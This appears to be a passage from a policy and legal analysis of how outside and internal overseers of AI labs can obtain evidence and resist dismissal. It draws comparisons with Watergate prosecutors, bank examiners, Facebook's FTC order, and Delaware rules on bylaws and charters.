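The lawsuit gives Bonta stronger tools than the subpoena did. Each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that withholds evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a central question in his case is what its executives knew and when, which METR's agreement with OpenAI had left out.

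The procedure is slow, though. Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, and Sutskever did not give his deposition until October 2025. A court could also dismiss the case before much evidence comes out, or the parties could settle and keep the documents private.

The financial threat is hard to judge. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misled user as a violation, the penalties could be enormous. Bonta also wants an order requiring the company to change its practices, which would matter more to an overseer than a fine.

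### The FTC and its own superior

The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. A person familiar with the demands told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, which reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the inquiry began that summer.

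Federal law lets the FTC use these demands to obtain documents, written answers and sworn testimony about unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If it refuses, the FTC, like Bonta, has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Curi's source said the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. A chief executive can decline an interview with METR, but would then have to answer the FTC's questions or claim a legal right not to.

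The limit to unfair or deceptive practices could prevent the FTC from investigating some lies. The commission would have an obvious interest if a chief executive told customers that a model had passed a safety test when it hadn't. But it might struggle to explain how he had deceived a consumer if he told only his directors. Shareholders, securities regulators or the board would then have a better claim to investigate.

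The FTC's staff do not work for Altman or Amodei, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can dismiss their commissioners at will. Curi reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and describes the administration as increasingly aggressive toward AI companies. Nobody has reported that the White House tried to protect either lab, but a later president friendly with a lab's chief executive could have the inquiry dropped without showing cause. Bonta answers to California's voters, so the state's investigation would not depend on the president's goodwill.

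### Requests from Congress

Members of Congress have mostly sent letters. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs, and the company replied without releasing them. In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions about the intrusion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

Such letters have no legal force. A committee can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls them. Even if the full chamber voted to hold a witness in contempt, it would usually have to rely on the Justice Department to prosecute. OpenAI could therefore decline Casar's request for logs and risk little more than bad publicity, whereas ignoring Bonta's subpoena could bring it before a judge.

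### How far an assessor resembles a bank examiner

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fits the assessors' daily work. Large American banks have long had examiners who work on the premises, attend meetings and learn how the business runs. Six METR employees with desks and access to internal tools could learn about Anthropic in much the same way, and would notice things that a visitor with a list of questions would miss.

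The comparison between METR and bank examiners fails because their access comes from different sources. An OCC examiner's powers come from a federal statute, so the bank cannot end them. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If Anthropic asked METR to leave, METR could complain publicly but could not make the company let it back in.

An examiner's agency can also order a bank to fix what the examiner finds. METR can only recommend changes.

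Who pays the investigator seems less important. The OCC gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot stop paying if it dislikes a finding. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI but still depends on it for computing power, devices and further access.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can warn the public sooner. Bank examination reports are confidential, so the public may learn of an examiner's warnings only after a bank fails. METR told the public within weeks that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. Government examiners' access can shrink too, as it did when the head of the OCC limited how many days they spend at banks.

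Existing law provides one way to install an outsider whom a lab could not dismiss. When a government wins or settles a lawsuit, the court's order sometimes appoints a monitor who works inside the company and reports to the judge. If California's case ended with such an order, the monitor would be closer to a resident examiner than anything OpenAI's four pilots provide.

### What agreements can do that subpoenas cannot

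Agreements have so far produced technical evidence faster than subpoenas. METR published its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, based on more than a thousand transcripts, four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. Bonta's investigation began in September, and in mid-November he was still complaining about a few dozen redacted messages. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of agreements, because OpenAI had little reason to resist METR, which could not ask about OpenAI's managers, and every reason to be careful with an official who might use the company's answers in court.

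Outside assessors can also see material that neither Bonta nor the FTC is known to have seen. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved what METR could disclose. A government lawyer might not know that such material exists or how to interpret it.

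Agreements also let outsiders investigate earlier than subpoenas do, since a subpoena usually follows an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Embedded assessors can study these before anything goes wrong.

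All of this requires the company to trust the assessors with its secrets, which could be stolen. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab would share fewer documents if it expected every one to leak or end up in a lawsuit.

Yet an agreement can also make a later subpoena more effective. Jaworski could describe the tapes he wanted because he had the White House's daily logs. An attorney general could use Transluce's public list of refused requests to decide what to ask for, and Transluce's unredacted report will be in the files of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which California is already suing. OpenAI's lawyers have probably noticed this, and they may advise the company to show the next assessor less.

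## What removal protection would change in a lab

Limits on dismissal were only one of the things that decided how the earlier inquiries turned out.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who removes | On what grounds | Who judges the grounds | Access to evidence | Outside enforcer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, 1973 | Attorney General | Attorney General | "Extraordinary improprieties" | Attorney General, then a court after the event | Grand jury subpoena | Courts | Lost his job illegally; Nixon gave up most of the tapes |
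| Jaworski, 1973–74 | Acting Attorney General | Attorney General, if leaders of Congress agreed | Same as Cox | Leaders of Congress | Trial subpoena | Courts, with impeachment behind them | Kept his job and got the tapes |
| Independent counsel, to 1999 | Three judges | Attorney General | Good cause | Courts | Grand jury subpoena | Courts | Congress let the law lapse |
| Inspectors general, 2025 | President, with the Senate's consent | President | Any, after 30 days' notice to Congress | Nobody | Right to agency records | Congress | Lost their jobs without notice; a judge reinstated nobody |
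| Head of risk at a large US bank | Board or its risk committee | Board or its risk committee | Any lawful reason | The board | Direct access to the board | OCC | No study isolates the effect of the removal rule |
| German data protection officer | Employer | Employer | A reason serious enough for dismissal without notice | Labour courts | Right to personal data and the operations that use it | Courts and data protection authorities | Courts rejected one removal and allowed another |
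| Anthropic's safety officer | Policy does not say | Policy does not say | No limit stated | Policy does not say | No right stated | California's attorney general, for some published promises | Untested |
| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Fellow directors | Fellow directors | Untested | Untested | Directors' right to company records | Delaware courts, which nobody used | Dismissed Altman, then took him back |
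| OpenAI's three researchers, 2026 | Management | Management | Any lawful reason, as far as outsiders know | OpenAI | Whatever their jobs gave them | None has acted | Lost their jobs |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, by agreement | Anthropic | Any | Anthropic | Employee-like access | None | Published two reports, with redactions |

Jaworski and the independent counsels had three things that nobody inside an AI lab is known to have together: a limit on their dismissal, someone outside the executive branch to judge whether that limit applied, and a way to get evidence through a court.

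### Where a chief executive's power comes from

The argument that a subordinate cannot compel a superior assumes that the subordinate has only the power the superior delegates. This assumption suited Nixon's lawyers, because a president has no superior inside the executive branch.

A chief executive answers to the board, so the chief executive's authority is also delegated. If the board assigns a safety officer to collect evidence for it, the officer's authority comes from the board, not the chief executive. A chief executive who refuses to hand over messages is then disobeying the board.

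This works only if the board has given the officer that task. An officer whose duties come from the chief executive is still in the position Nixon's lawyers described, even if the directors like the officer's work. The same argument applies to the board, because an officer who acts for the board cannot compel it.

Delaware judges protect the board's power to choose executives, even from a majority shareholder. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), John Gorman controlled most of the votes at Westech Capital, a financial company. He changed the bylaws to let shareholders dismiss officers, then dismissed the chief executive and took the job himself. Vice Chancellor Noble held the new bylaw invalid because choosing who runs the company is one of the board's most important functions. He wrote that a majority shareholder who wants a different chief executive should use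 his votes to change the board.

That advice also shows that the argument against the safety officer is strong again when a founder holds most of the votes. The founder cannot give orders to an officer who works for the board, but can usually replace the directors who appointed the officer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is in that position. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have less formal control over their boards, though Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 after the board fired him.

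Even at Meta, working for the board would give the officer some protection. To fire an officer the board supported, Zuckerberg would have to remove directors publicly and find others willing to take their seats, which is harder than having a manager dismiss an employee. Albert and Simon made the same point about Nixon's unused power to fire Jaworski.

Two reporting lines could confuse the staff, though. If the chief executive tells an engineer to delete old messages and the safety officer says to keep them, the engineer needs to know whom to obey. Noble saw a related problem in Gorman's bylaw, under which the shareholders could dismiss an officer, the board could dismiss the replacement, and so on indefinitely.

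A lab's board could avoid most of this by giving the officer final say over evidence and nothing else. The chief executive would still decide whether to release a model, and the officer would investigate how that decision was made. The officer could not stop a dangerous release, but would also never have to investigate their own decisions, as Anthropic's officer might.

### One investigation under three arrangements

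Suppose a model fails a test of whether it helps people build biological weapons, and the lab releases it two weeks later anyway. The safety officer wants the chief executive's messages from those two weeks, to learn who overrode the result and what the directors heard about it. The lab could have one of three arrangements:

- **A:** The officer is an at-will employee who reports to the chief executive.
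- **B:** Only the independent directors can dismiss the officer, and only for listed reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty.
- **C:** The officer has the protection in B, a right to see company records and a budget that the directors fix in advance. Staff must preserve evidence, and the company must notify a public authority if anyone blocks the inquiry.

| What the chief executive tries | A | B | C |
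|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Works | Works unless the directors step in | Breaks a company rule and triggers a notice to the authority |
| Delay | Works | Works until the directors lose patience | Works only until a deadline |
| Dismissal | Works at once | Needs the directors' votes and a listed reason | Same as B, and the authority hears of the attempt |
| Abolition of the post | Works as an ordinary reorganisation | May work, unless the rule covers the post as well as the person | Same gap as B, but the evidence survives and the authority hears of it |
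| Budget cuts | Work | Work | Need the directors' agreement |
| Pressure on directors | Unnecessary | The best tactic left | Can still stop the board from acting, but cannot keep the matter inside the company |

Removal protection does little to stop a chief executive from withholding evidence. An officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss can keep asking for the messages, but the chief executive can still refuse each time. The protection helps mainly by giving the directors time to take an interest in the dispute.

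Facebook, now Meta, has worked under parts of B and C since 2020. It had broken an earlier privacy settlement with the FTC and paid $5 billion under a new one. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out the terms, which last at least 20 years. A committee of independent directors approves the compliance officers who run Facebook's privacy programme, and only a majority of that committee can remove them.

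The order gives the strongest access right to an outside assessor, whom the FTC must approve. Facebook has to give the assessor all relevant material that is not legally privileged, and the assessor may not rely mainly on management's statements. Every quarter the assessor meets the committee without management present. The FTC can also demand documents and sworn testimony from Facebook on 14 days' notice. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

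A chief executive who knows that the officer can read messages may switch to phone calls, and a duty to preserve evidence doesn't require anyone to make a record of a call. Facebook's order partly addresses this by making the company create records. For each new product that poses a material privacy risk, Facebook must write a report describing the risks, the safeguards it chose, and any known safeguards it rejected and why. Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order.

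A lab could similarly require whoever overrides a failed test to sign a statement of the reasons before the release. The chief executive could still make the decision by phone and write down a false reason, but an investigator could check the statement against the test results and other people's memories. A release without a signed statement would break the rule. Executives would probably be less candid on paper, a drawback the Supreme Court took seriously in the tapes case.

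An access right puts sensitive material in front of more people, any of whom might leak it or look at something they shouldn't. The dismissals at OpenAI show how badly informal access can go. In their letter, Tomek Korbak and colleagues say that an executive's emails appeared in Jasmine Wang's inbox mixed with her own, and that she clicked on a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it.

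A written procedure would have protected both OpenAI and the researchers. In the example, an outside lawyer could search the chief executive's account for the relevant two weeks, log every message opened, and give the officer only those about the test, much as Judge Sirica screened Nixon's tapes. The officer would not need access to the model weights, which a thief would most want.

Protection against dismissal also keeps some bad officers in their jobs. One might misread a failed test and spend months investigating a chief executive who did nothing wrong. Ilya Sutskever's unchecked memo about Sam Altman shows that even a senior insider can make serious accusations on thin evidence.

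A lab could reduce the damage by including incompetence among the listed reasons for dismissal, giving the officer a fixed term, and having the directors hear the chief executive's side before they act on a report. Facebook's order goes further and lists no reasons, so its committee can remove a compliance officer it has lost confidence in without proving anything. That may be the better rule where the directors are independent. Listed reasons are useful mainly where directors might give in to the chief executive, because the directors would have to justify the dismissal with a reason that a court could examine.

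**The post and its budget.** In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, these seemed to be the teams responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for Meta's products, announced the cuts himself. He said technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

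Meta may well have been right about the technology, and an officer's own decision to reorganise is poor evidence that anyone was trying to weaken him. Still, the order protects the compliance officers but not their staff. A hostile chief executive could leave a safety officer in place but remove the staff who read the messages. Arrangement C prevents this only if the directors fix the budget before a dispute begins, and for longer than the dispute lasts.

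**Pressure on directors.** Under B, a chief executive who wants the officer gone has to persuade the directors, and one who controls enough votes can threaten their seats. A bylaw that makes directors harder to remove will not solve this. A Delaware judge struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required two-thirds of the shareholders' votes to remove a director, because the state's statute lets a simple majority do it (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause*, 2017).

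The FTC therefore had Facebook put the two-thirds rule in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. Shareholders need that majority to remove a member of the privacy committee for good-faith work on the committee, or for any other reason used to get around the rule. (The FTC's summary describes a supermajority of the board, but the clause refers to shareholders' votes.) Zuckerberg had more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he would have needed other shareholders' votes.

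The rule cannot make directors brave, and a director who wants to stay on good terms with a famous founder may give in without being threatened. The notice to a public authority in C helps because it does not depend on a vote. The directors could still do nothing, but they would know that a prosecutor might later ask them why.

### An illustrative calculation

The investigation succeeds if the officer keeps the job, gets the evidence, and persuades the board to act. In a simple model, the chance of success is the chances of these three things multiplied together. The numbers below are invented for illustration, because nobody has the data to estimate real ones.

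| Arrangement | Officer survives | Gets evidence | Board acts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |

Removal protection more than doubles the chance of success, but the officer still fails more than six times in seven. Even an officer whom nobody could dismiss would succeed only 15% of the time, because the other two factors multiply to 0.15. To exceed 15%, the lab would have to improve the officer's access to evidence or the board's willingness to act.

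The model wrongly assumes that the three factors are independent. A chief executive has more reason to dismiss an officer who is about to read damaging messages, as Nixon did when Cox was about to get the tapes. For an access right without removal protection, the model gives a 16% chance of success (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5), slightly more than B. If using the access right halved the officer's chance of keeping the job to 0.2, the chance of success would be only 8%. Access and protection are therefore worth more together than the model suggests.

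The board's attitude also affects the officer's survival. Suppose that half of all labs have boards that would always act on the evidence and half have boards that never would. The officer can succeed only at the first half. A chief executive with a vigilant board would probably hesitate to dismiss the officer even under A, so survival at those labs might already be 0.7. If it is 0.1 at the others, the average is still 0.4. The chance of success under A is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 10.5%. Raising survival to 0.9 gives the same 13.5% as before, but the gain is much smaller. Removal protection therefore adds less than it appears to if the boards that would use the evidence already protect the officer informally.

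Evidence and board action are linked too. A clear message from the chief executive ordering staff to ignore the test would persuade directors who would have dismissed a rumour. Outside notice might also make them more willing to act. If C raised the board-action factor from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of success would be about 50%.

### How a company can bind itself

None of these arrangements is worth much if the lab can cancel it when an inquiry starts, and a lab can break a voluntary promise without cancelling it. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed the White House's accord on superintelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after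 signing, and argues that a company under such a regime will share what it wants and hide the rest (2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

The dismissals did not clearly break the accord, and nobody could have taken OpenAI to court if they had. Gesell found that Elliot Richardson's promises to the Senate were also unenforceable, but two men refused to fire Cox because of them.

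A bylaw binds the company more firmly than a policy does. Delaware's statute does not address how a company may remove its officers. In *Gorman*, the Delaware Court of Chancery suggested that a bylaw merely prescribing how the board removes officers "would perhaps be permissible". That description seems to cover a rule that the board may dismiss the safety officer only after the independent directors approve the dismissal and give written reasons.

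A bylaw that also limits the reasons for dismissal is riskier. Bylaws may regulate how directors make a decision, but they may not require a decision that would breach the directors' duties to the company. Directors who thought the safety officer was harming the company, but had no listed reason to dismiss the officer, might ask a court to set the bylaw aside.

Shareholders can repeal a bylaw. The board can too if the certificate of incorporation gives it that power, as many certificates do, but a committee of directors cannot. In the New York Supreme Court's *In re Buckley* (1944), shareholders had adopted a bylaw that stopped the directors from removing the chairman without cause. The judge found it hard to believe that the shareholders had meant to let the directors repeal a limit on their own power. A Delaware lab would be unwise to rely on an old decision from a New York trial court,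 so its lawyers should specify in the certificate who can repeal the rule.

The **certificate of incorporation** is the safer place to limit the reasons for removal, because the Delaware Code expressly allows the certificate to depart from the usual rule that the board manages the company. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* notes, for example, that a certificate can reserve the power to remove officers for shareholders, which a bylaw cannot do. Changing the certificate normally takes a proposal from the board and a vote of the shareholders, which is a small obstacle at a lab whose founders control both. Facebook had to promise the FTC not to change its two-thirds clause while the order lasts.

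A safety officer's contract could promise a fixed term, list the permitted reasons for dismissal and require the company to make a large payment if it broke those terms. But the two sides could agree to change the contract, or the company could break it and pay. A payment of several years' salary would not deter a lab with billions in revenue, though it might make the officer less afraid of losing the job.

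The lab could also make the promise to a shareholder, such as a nonprofit, that has its own reasons to enforce it. Delaware law has recently become more favorable to such agreements. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed a contract giving its founder substantial rights over its governance. The Court of Chancery later held the contract invalid because it interfered with the board's management of the company, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains.

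Delaware's legislature responded in 2024 by letting boards grant contractual rights to shareholders, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund that challenged the contract had sued too late. A late challenge can still defeat a contract that was void from the start, but the challenger must show that the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis's *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (2026).

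A lab could probably agree not to dismiss its safety officer without a nonprofit shareholder's consent, and the nonprofit could sue if the lab broke that agreement. The nonprofit could also waive the promise, so its own independence matters. The same law would let a founder get a contractual veto over who becomes safety officer, and founders usually have better lawyers and more bargaining power than the people who investigate them.

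**Undertakings to a regulator** are the hardest protection for a company to escape, because it cannot release itself. Breaking one can be expensive, as Facebook's $5 billion payment shows. But the regulator can agree to relax the terms, and FTC orders are less secure than a state attorney general's because the President has had control over the FTC since *Slaughter*. OpenAI's existing undertakings to Delaware and California do not protect a safety officer's job, but a settlement of California's lawsuit could include terms like Facebook's.

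### Getting the job back

An officer dismissed in breach of a binding rule may still receive only money. Courts have long been reluctant to make an employer take back someone it does not want, partly because damages can replace lost wages and partly because judges cannot easily supervise people who must work together but distrust each other. This approach is reasonable for most employees but works badly for an overseer, because much of the loss falls on the directors and the public, who needed the officer's findings.

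Inspectors general and other government overseers have had similar trouble. Trial judges ordered the reinstatement of Rebecca Slaughter at the FTC and Gwynne Wilcox at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers. But the Supreme Court suspended both orders while the cases continued, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A safety officer at a Delaware company may have a better route, because the Court of Chancery can decide who validly holds a corporate office. If the bylaws let only the independent directors dismiss the officer and the chief executive does it alone, the court could find that the dismissal never took effect, which is different from ordering the company to rehire someone. The court can also keep people in their positions while it decides. In *Gorman*, Noble let the chief executive whom Gorman had tried to oust remain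 on the board as its chairman while the rest of the case went on.

The safety officer could use this route only if the bylaws or a board resolution had created the office, so a job title alone would not be enough. The route would also help only against dismissal by people who lacked the authority to do it. If the independent directors followed the procedure but dismissed the officer for a bad reason, the officer would probably be limited to damages.

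Evidence could also be lost before a lawsuit over the officer's removal ends. While the court decides who holds the post, a deputy should carry on the inquiry, and the duty to preserve the chief executive's messages should stay in force.
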